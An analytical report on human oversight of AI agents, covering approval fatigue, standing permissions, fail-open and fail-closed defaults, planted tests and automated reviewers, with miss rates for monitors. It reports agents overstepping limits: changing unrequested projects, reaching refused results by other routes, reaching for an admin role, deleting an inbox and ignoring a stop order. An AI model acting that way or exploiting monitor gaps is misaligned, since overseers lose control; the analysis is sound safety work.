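Passing tests can falsely reassure overseers. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most hidden faults even though the instructions warned them that the visible check covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that improvement. Most overseers of real agents never get this kind of feedback.

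Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did something else and came back to inspect what it had built. Some said they chose not to pay attention because the task wasn't important enough to check. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

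Developers can sensibly supervise code by checking it afterwards, because they can usually correct it before anyone uses it. This doesn't help when an action takes effect immediately and can't be undone. If an agent deletes the live database while the developer is watching YouTube, the developer will find out too late to stop it.

People appear more careful in surveys than in experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

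Most respondents said they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. If they do, they should be most likely to catch the actions that could do the most damage. Anthropic's result gives some reason to doubt this, since its testers approved most of the commands the company considered clearly dangerous.

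Survey respondents may also approve actions they say they would never allow. In the survey, 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access, and 23% said they would never let it delete anything. Volunteers in the simulated day approved 24 of the 56 actions to which they had said "never". However, the two groups differ, and the survey doesn't record what respondents actually approve. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

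### Permissions that outlast the request

Many tools let the user approve an action and all later ones like it. In Claude Code, this option is called "don't ask again". This saves time, but it means the user also approves actions they have never seen.

Suppose a developer approves several harmless Python scripts and then, tired of the prompts, allows every command that begins with "python". A Python script can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, so the rule permits almost anything. If the agent later writes a script that empties the wrong folder, the developer has in effect already approved it, and the agent can run it without a prompt.

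Standing permissions are common. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had a hand-written rule that allows shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures are better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because they count people who arranged not to see requests.

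Let *w* be the share of harmful proposals that a standing permission covers. The agent no longer asks about these, so

P(harmful proposal goes through) = 1 − (1 − *w*)·*a*·*d*.

Standing permissions remove more protection when the overseer catches more harmful proposals. With an ask rate of 0.95, 5% of harmful proposals get through even with a perfect overseer. If a standing permission covers half of all harmful proposals, that share rises to about 53%. With an overseer whose catch rate is 0.136, it rises only from 87% to 94%.

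A rule that approves some actions automatically can also improve protection if it removes enough prompts to keep the overseer alert. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 17% early in a session and 5% late in a session. If the rule raised the rate for the remaining requests from 5% to 17%, the overseer would stop more harm than before as long as the rule covered less than about 71% of harmful proposals (1 − 0.05/0.17). A rule that only lets the agent list and read files would probably meet this condition, unless the main danger is a leak, but one that allows every Python command probably wouldn't. The calculation assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline among Anthropic's testers, which remains uncertain.

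If an overseer clicks "don't ask again" without reading the request, every later action that fits the rule also goes through. Software that learns from past decisions could have the same effect even if nobody sets a rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system that treated them as preferences would learn to approve the kinds of requests its user had stopped reading.

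A permission can also cover more than the user intended. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so the user saw no warning prompt.

Refusals can be too narrow in the same way. After another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits they had tried to set. An agent that looks for an alternative may be doing what the user wants. But if it reaches the same harmful result by a route that needs no approval, the refusal has prevented nothing, even though the catch rate counts every refused request as harm prevented. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

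A user's standing refusal works only if the software applies it correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a prototype that used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, the prototype failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed blocks from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

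Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the automated check. These permissions stay in the user's settings, so if the user switches to another mode, they apply again and the agent can run those commands without asking.

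## What the system does when nobody answers

When the server-maintenance agent asks for approval at two in the morning and its overseer is asleep, the designer's default applies because nobody is there to decide. This differs from the case of the developer who allows every Python command in advance, who has at least made a decision.

### Consent and veto

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rank automation on a scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. When the overseer is absent, the important difference is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

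The two levels also differ when the overseer is inattentive. Under a veto rule, the agent goes ahead with everything if the overseer ignores the screen. Under a consent rule, the agent stops and can't continue until the overseer at least clicks.

If nobody answers, a consent scheme blocks the action (it fails closed), while a veto scheme lets the action proceed (it fails open). Engineers also use these terms for other failures, such as a crashed server or a lost connection. A consent scheme can fail open by accident during such a failure, for example if the program that delivers the requests treats an error message as a yes.

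In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave a classic argument for failing closed. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block too much, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids something tends to let too much through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

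They were writing about access to stored information, but their argument also applies to approval requests. Suppose the server agent sends its requests to the address of someone who has left the company. A fail-closed agent stops working and somebody complains the next morning, while a fail-open agent could run for months without an overseer.

### What each default lets through

Let *r*, the response rate, be the share of requests that the overseer answers in time, and let *d* now be the catch rate among the harmful requests that get an answer. Under fail-open, a harmful request passes unless the overseer both answers and refuses:

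P(passes, fail-open) = 1 − *r*·*d*

Under fail-closed, it passes only if the overseer answers and approves:

P(passes, fail-closed) = *r*·(1 − *d*)

The difference is 1 − *r*, the share of requests that nobody answers.

| Response rate and catch rate | Passes under fail-open | Passes under fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7, *d* = 1 | 30% | 0% |
| *r* = 0.7, *d* = 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| *r* = 0.7, *d* = 0.136 | 90% | 60% |
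| *r* = 1, *d* = 0.136 | 86% | 86% |

Failing closed removes all the harm that comes from absence, but it doesn't prevent harm from careless approval. In the last row, the overseer answers every request, so the default never applies. Neither default affects harmful actions that the agent takes without asking.

If the overseer is equally likely to miss harmless requests, failing closed at a response rate of 0.7 also holds up 30% of them, or 60 a day for the server agent.

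### When the delay is worth it

Answered requests have the same result under both rules, so the choice depends only on the unanswered ones. Let *p* be the share of these that are harmful, *H* the average harm if one goes ahead, and *D* the average loss from holding up a harmless one. If stopping is itself safe, failing closed is better when

*p*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*D*.

This condition doesn't depend on how carefully the overseer reads. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, failing closed is worthwhile only when *H* is more than about 2,000 times *D*. If holding up a harmless request wastes ten dollars of work, a harmful action would have to do more than about $20,000 of damage. Actions differ widely in how much damage they can do, so it makes sense to set the default separately for each kind.

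The loss from delay depends on how long the agent waits for an answer and what it can do in the meantime. An agent that can't continue without an answer may lose a whole night to one request, but one that can work on other tasks loses little. The share of harmful requests may also be higher when the overseer is away, because companies often schedule large deletions and data transfers at night, when few people are using the servers.

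Failing closed can discourage requests for approval if the model chooses whether to ask. The mostly safe action from the Off-Switch Game was worth 0.79 on average if the agent acted alone and 0.99 if it asked a perfect overseer. If the overseer answers a fraction *r* of requests and an unanswered request is worth nothing, asking is worth 0.99·*r*. Once *r* falls below about 80%, that is less than acting alone, so a well-meaning agent would stop asking. Under fail-open it would keep asking, because an unanswered action goes ahead just as it would have without the request. An approval gate in the surrounding software avoids this problem by taking the choice away from the model.

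### Late answers and hurried ones

An unanswered request may wait in a queue until the overseer arrives in the morning, and they may then approve the whole queue in bulk. Suppose they catch half of the harmful requests they answer promptly, but only 13.6% of those in the queue, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. If they answer 70% of requests promptly, the share of harmful requests that eventually passes is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.864, or about 61%. That is close to the 65% that passes under fail-open, so making requests wait adds little protection.

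Letting the request expire avoids this, as long as the agent doesn't resubmit it in the morning. Expiry also prevents stale approvals, because a folder that was empty at two in the morning may contain a colleague's work by nine.

A company might instead send requests to the overseer's phone to raise the response rate. Under fail-closed, this can increase harm, because a harmful request can pass only if the overseer answers it. If the response rate rises from 0.7 to 0.95 but hurried reading lowers the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the share of harmful requests that pass rises from 35% to about 67%.

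### When stopping is dangerous

Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as the safe outcome because a locked file harms nobody immediately, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane whenever the driver fails to respond.

SAE J3016, the standard that classifies driving automation, separates Level 3 from Level 4 by who must act when the system can't keep driving. At both levels, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. At Level 3, it asks the person to take over when it reaches its limits or something fails, and safety depends on that person being ready. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe state even if nobody responds, for example by parking on the hard shoulder. Some Level 3 cars can also do this in some circumstances, but the standard doesn't require it.

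If 1,000 Level 3 cars each ask their driver to take over once a week, and drivers respond in time to 99% of requests, nobody takes over in time in ten cars each week. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on the response rate, but it depends heavily on the car's own ability to stop safely.

Staying ready to take over is also hard. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in a design standard that people's awareness of what a system is doing "cannot be sustained passively", and that reducing their active involvement may slow their response in an emergency. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, argues for more human interaction at Level 3 than the SAE definition provides.

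Software agents can face the same problem. If the server agent stops to ask a question halfway through moving a database, it may leave some records on the old server and some on the new one. Its designer could require approval before the first step, when waiting is still safe. For questions that come up later, the equivalent of Level 4 is a tested way to undo the move, such as having the agent restore a complete copy of the old database if nobody answers within ten minutes.

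### Patriot in 2003

With the Patriot missile system, both firing and holding fire can kill people. In an account for the think tank CNAS (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire by itself, and the crew has very little time to veto a launch they think is wrong.

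During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But in two other incidents, Patriot units fired at coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified as attacking missiles, and three crew members died. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculates that these incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements (two of eleven) and calls that rate unacceptable.

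The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, and Patriot units had weak links to the rest of the air defence network.

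The board cautions that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, so the case doesn't prove that a consent rule would have saved the aircraft. A crew that trusted the software might have approved the same launches.

It also doesn't prove that firing by default was wrong for a crew with no time to respond. If the system had held fire by default and nobody had answered in any of the eleven engagements, the two aircraft would have been safe, but nine missiles would have got through. Firing by default does less harm overall if an unopposed missile is, on average, more than two-ninths as harmful as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. Those changes should help crews respond in time and recognise a mistake under either default.

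### What agent products do

Most agent products whose documentation covers what happens when nobody answers require consent. In an international report on AI safety research and agent risks, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find that approval systems from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain all pause the agent before an important action and resume it only after an explicit, recorded decision.

OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, also had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail. It covered users who started a task and then left, even if the agent never reached a step that needed approval. But it could establish only that the user was present, and they might not be reading the page.

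Products differ in how long they wait for approval. Temporal, which makes software for running long tasks reliably, describes an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely without using computing power. The developer can set a time limit, which still applies if the program crashes and restarts. If the limit passes or the overseer refuses, the agent cancels the action. Strands Agents, another set of developer tools, cancels any action that is neither permitted in advance nor approved by a person, according to its *Human in the Loop* documentation.

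Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a similar pause in a to-do list application. Before a bulk deletion or another high-impact step, the automation sends a short question and waits. For inactive projects, the user can archive them, delete them or do nothing, so someone who is unsure can pick a harmless option instead of approving or refusing a deletion.

When the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A mistaken block therefore usually means only one more attempt, and the agent can keep working while the user is away. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If it has no screen on which to ask, it shuts down the run. This is fail-closed, but it could leave a job half-finished, which is the danger that a Level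 4 design has to handle.

Some products let the agent act first. Sam B.'s *Human intervention and review*, a help page from the automation company Magical, describes a mode in which the agent acts immediately and a person reviews its decisions within a set period. The page recommends this mode where speed matters and mistakes are recoverable, and suggests asking whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. It usually would be for a misplaced log file, but probably not for a payment to a fraudster.

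### If strict defaults make people switch the checks off

A fail-closed default protects only users who leave it on. People who return from lunch to find the agent has been waiting for an hour have a reason to turn off its approval requests. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this problem too, and another of their principles, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

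The formulas show how much of this a strict default can withstand. Suppose that failing closed leads some users to switch off all checks, that these users account for a share *u* of harmful requests, and that nobody would switch off a fail-open system. Failing closed still lets less harm through if

*u* < (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*·(1 − *d*)).

With a response rate of 0.7 and a catch rate of 0.5, the limit is about 46%. If overseers answer 95% of requests, it drops to about 10%, because few requests go unanswered. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so a figure above 10% is plausible. But many of those users may skip prompts because there are too many of them, and would do so however the system handled unanswered ones.

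The objection is therefore strongest where people nearly always answer and a strict default covers everything the agent does. A designer can limit the default to irreversible actions and let the agent continue the rest of its task while it waits for an answer. A user who comes back from lunch then finds one pending deletion and an hour of finished work, and has less reason to turn the checks off.

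## Which safeguards make up for an unreliable overseer

A fail-closed default helps only with requests that nobody answers. When the overseer does answer, but badly, something else has to reduce the harm. Over a year, the expected harm is

(number of harmful proposals) × (1 − *a*·*d*) × (average harm of each one that goes through).

A safeguard can raise the ask rate *a* or the catch rate *d*, reduce the number of harmful proposals, or make the ones that go through less damaging. The last two work even if the overseer approves everything.

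### Fewer requests and whole plans

An overseer who receives fewer harmless requests should tire less and catch more of the harmful ones, but the gain may be small. Even if the server-maintenance agent's overseer always did as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they would still let through 83% of harmful requests.

More selective prompts didn't make people more suspicious in the simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases either. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts in the group with automated review, compared with 39% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. Yet the group with automated review approved six of the seven overreaching actions at a higher rate, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The difference could be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

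Like a standing permission, a filter can keep harmful requests from reaching the overseer, which lowers the ask rate. A filter that raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 17% reduces harm only if it still sends the overseer more than 80% of harmful requests (0.136/0.17).

Reviewing whole plans gives the overseer more time for each decision. Someone who spends an hour a day on the server agent's 200 requests has 18 seconds for each. If those requests belong to ten tasks, the same hour allows six minutes per plan. A plan can also reveal a dangerous combination of steps, such as reading a customer file and then sending an e-mail. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that plan review can also reduce the number of harmful proposals.

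But one careless approval of a plan now covers about twenty actions. The plan also can't include what the agent discovers halfway through, and the agent may depart from it without the overseer noticing. Software can compare each action with the approved plan and request approval again when one falls outside it. The protection then depends on how many harmful departures the software recognises.

### Planted test requests

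Airports have long kept screeners alert to rare dangers by adding stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray pictures of real luggage. The screener learns straight away whether they caught the fake threat. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few of the images and test them again before they return to work.

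The method is meant to measure the catch rate and make threats seem less rare. Rarity affects how readily people report a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare.

For the server agent, two tests a day would raise the share of apparently harmful requests from 0.05% to about 1% and produce 500 results a year. If the true catch rate were near 50%, a year of results would be enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points. A month of testing, with some 40 results, would be enough to estimate it to within about 15 points.

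Tests can also help separate inattention from poor judgement. Some test requests should be so obviously dangerous that anyone who read them would refuse, and others should require thought. If an overseer refuses 60% of the obvious tests and 30% of the harder ones, the lapse rate is about 40%, and they recognise about half of the harder dangers they read. Shorter queues might reduce the lapses, but this overseer also needs training or clearer requests.

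More suspicion leads to more false refusals. The overseer with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 2.5 catches 31% of harmful requests. If tests lowered the threshold to 1.9, the overseer would catch 54% and stop about six more harmful actions each year, but false refusals would rise from about 310 to 1,400 a year. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least about 200 times as bad as a false refusal, so tests make most sense for requests that could cause severe damage.

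Tests also have to look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from one European airport, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, but they warn that screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

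Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. Their catch rate for real weapons could be lower, because some of the fakes are easy to recognise. The study examined how realistic the images are and didn't test whether seeing them helps screeners find real threats. The closest evidence that it might help is a laboratory result. Wolfe and colleagues improved detection with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback.

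### A second human

Besides sharing blind spots, two reviewers may each do less because they expect the other to notice a problem, an effect known as social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Together, the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

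Reduced effort explains this result by itself only if people working alone caught most failures. Suppose each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer failures than they would alone, and their misses are independent. The pair still does better than one person unless a person working alone catches about 89% of failures or more. If people working alone caught less than that, the two members of a pair must also have missed many of the same failures.

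Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found a much better result for pairs. Participants searched 320 images for a letter hidden in visual noise. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, so two independent inspectors with that rate would find about 64% between them. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 70.9%. The gap may be partly because inspectors who believed they had a partner did slightly better individually, although that difference could be chance.

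In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that the researchers had placed but presented as a first inspector's. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, well above the rate for one person.

Cymek suggests that workload may explain why earlier studies found more loafing, since participants in several of them had other tasks at the same time. People who oversee an agent usually have other work too, so their situation is closer to that of those participants. A company that adds a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer and give each reviewer individual feedback, which planted tests can provide.

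Even two independent reviewers can't make up for very low catch rates. If each catches 13.6% of harmful requests, together they catch 25%. Two reviewers who can each refuse a request also produce almost twice as many false refusals as one. The second reviewer is most useful when they know something the first doesn't, such as what a particular script does.

### An automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second AI model that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic described the design in an engineering post in March 2026. Edits within the project folder and actions such as reading files go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, whether or not the agent would have asked, so this safeguard raises the ask rate as well as the catch rate.

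The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so its decision is harder to influence with a persuasive explanation or a malicious web page. The reviewer also evaluates what a command will do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer examines the script, which the overseer who approved "python3 setup.py" failed to do.

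Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter either allows or blocks the action, blocking uncertain cases, and a slower stage rechecks anything the filter flagged. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, the server agent would face about 4,250 mistaken blocks a year with the filter alone and 200 with the full system. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

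Anthropic has published several miss rates for the full system, each measured on different material:

| Actions under review | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside the company | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the August experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements to the reviewer | Not reported | 7% |

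The 17% comes closest to everyday use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but was too permissive, wrongly concluding that the user had authorised the action.

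The reviewer nevertheless seems much better than people at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. In the signal detection model, missing 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless ones corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3.6, twice the estimate for the volunteers in the simulated day. The comparison is rough because the reviewer and the volunteers judged different actions, and the reviewer's two error rates come from different sets of actions.

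### What a human adds to the automated reviewer

The August experiment allows a more precise comparison, because testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands. The counts that Anthropic reports give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

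If either the testers or the automated reviewer could stop a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers would add only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers and the reviewer did not fail independently. Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 5% of those the reviewer missed (6 of 116). If the failures had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Some commands may have looked less dangerous to both.

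Suppose the server agent's overseer reads every request the automated reviewer allows. Each year, the reviewer would let through fewer than three of 25 harmful requests, along with nearly 50,000 harmless ones. By catching 5% of the harmful requests that remain, the overseer would stop one more harmful action about every seven years. The overseer would do better to focus on a few actions that could cause severe damage. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

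The joint catch rate depends heavily on whether the human or the automated reviewer makes the final decision. If a human could overrule every block, and testers behaved as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both the testers and the reviewer rejected would stay blocked, and the joint catch rate would fall from 89.6% to 13.0%. A warning from the automated reviewer in the prompt might well make people more careful, but the testers saw no such warning. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, auto mode is designed never to give approval, and users have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

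Human backup may also be weaker when people know that a machine has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked about 95% of the defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. They still went over almost all of each board, so a record of their activity would have shown them doing the job.

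### Does this only move the trust to another AI?

One objection is that a company worried about trusting one AI system gains little by trusting another to review it, since both may come from the same developer and share blind spots. A human overseer's mistakes affect one company, but if thousands of companies use the same AI reviewer, any danger it can't recognise will get past it at all of them. Anthropic also tuned its reviewer mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, so good results on those don't establish that it would stop an agent deliberately working against its user.

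Developers can test and correct an automated reviewer more thoroughly than a person. They can give it thousands of harmful commands in an afternoon. After Apollo Research reported successful attacks on Anthropic's automated reviewer, Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

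A company that keeps a human overseer still has to trust AI. If the overseer catches 13.6% of harmful requests, the company already relies on the agent not to make them, and the automated reviewer is a clear improvement. A company whose overseers read every request carefully has less reason to switch, and Anthropic grants that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for such a company. This argument for the reviewer is weakest for agents that might try to avoid detection, because the published tests provide the least evidence about them.

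### Limits that work without a decision

An agent can't delete a database that it has no permission to change. Restricting access reduces the number of harmful actions an agent can take, whether or not the overseer is paying attention. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer noticed the mismatch. If the agent's own account had been unable to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the reviewer had missed it.

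The software has to enforce such a limit, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Access limits fail when the job requires the dangerous permission. The server agent must delete old logs, so it needs permission to delete some files. Tight limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, needs new settings for each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. Users who find this tiresome may remove the limits.

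Backups reduce the damage from harmful actions that the overseer approves. Suppose each of the server agent's 25 harmful proposals a year would cause $20,000 of damage. With an overseer who catches 13.6% of them, the expected loss is about $432,000 a year. If backups cut the damage from four-fifths of these actions to $1,000 each, the loss falls to about $104,000. Without backups, the overseer would have to catch 79% of the harmful proposals to reduce the loss that much.

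Backups are a reliable safeguard only if the agent can't delete or alter them and someone has tested that they can restore the data. Restoring data doesn't undo a leak or reverse a payment, so limits on the agent's access matter more than backups for preventing those harms.

A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to notice a mistake. If the server agent moves folders to a holding area for 30 days before deleting them, a colleague who needs one will probably ask where it went. That colleague doesn't have to understand the command or even know about the request. But the delay gives no protection if nobody uses the folder in that time, as may happen with tax records or an archive.

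The argument for these limits is based on how they work, not on experiments with overseers. They also reduce the damage from the automated reviewer's mistakes, so the limits and the reviewer work well together.

### An agent that allows for a careless overseer

A well-meaning agent can also hold back if it knows that approval means little. If asking takes no time or effort, the agent should abstain when

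*d* < 1 − (1 − *f*)·E[U⁺]/E[U⁻],

where *f* is again the share of harmless requests that the overseer wrongly refuses. Suppose the overseer makes no false refusals. For a type of command that is harmful once in 2,000 times, but then does 10,000 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the limit is about 0.8. If the harm is only 100 times as large, asking is worthwhile even with an overseer who approves everything.

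An agent that followed this rule with an overseer like Anthropic's testers would still propose deleting log files but not live databases. It would make fewer harmful proposals but also do less useful work. It might also find a reversible way to do the task or wait for a more careful reviewer.

To decide when to hold back, the agent needs a good estimate of how likely each type of action is to cause harm, and how much. It also needs to know how often the overseer catches harmful requests, and planted tests would give only a rough estimate of that in the first month. If the agent confidently mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one, it will see no reason to hold back.

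The rule must also treat a low catch rate only as a possible reason to do less, never as a reason to act without approval. Otherwise, an agent that considers its overseer useless would stop asking. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the estimate and the rule in the software around the model. This also avoids giving the agent detailed knowledge of when its overseer is paying attention, which would be dangerous if its aims differed from the overseer's. The support for this safeguard is theoretical, and it depends more on the agent's judgement and goodwill than any of the others.

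### Which safeguard suits which failure

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above. It favours safeguards that still work when the overseer doesn't.

| How the overseer fails | Safeguards, most useful first | Reason for the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1. Access limits and backups; 2. automated reviewer; 3. planted tests; 4. plan review | The automated reviewer can be too permissive as well |
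| Inattentive | 1. Automated reviewer; 2. access limits and backups; 3. planted tests; 4. second human with individual feedback; 5. fewer requests | It blocks the same share of dangerous commands in long sessions as in short ones |
| Unable to judge | 1. Automated reviewer; 2. access limits and backups; 3. second human with the missing knowledge; 4. plan review | It can examine the contents of a script the agent has written |
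| Absent | 1. Access limits and backups, with a fail-closed default; 2. automated reviewer; 3. a plan approved in advance; 4. an agent that abstains | They need nobody to be present |
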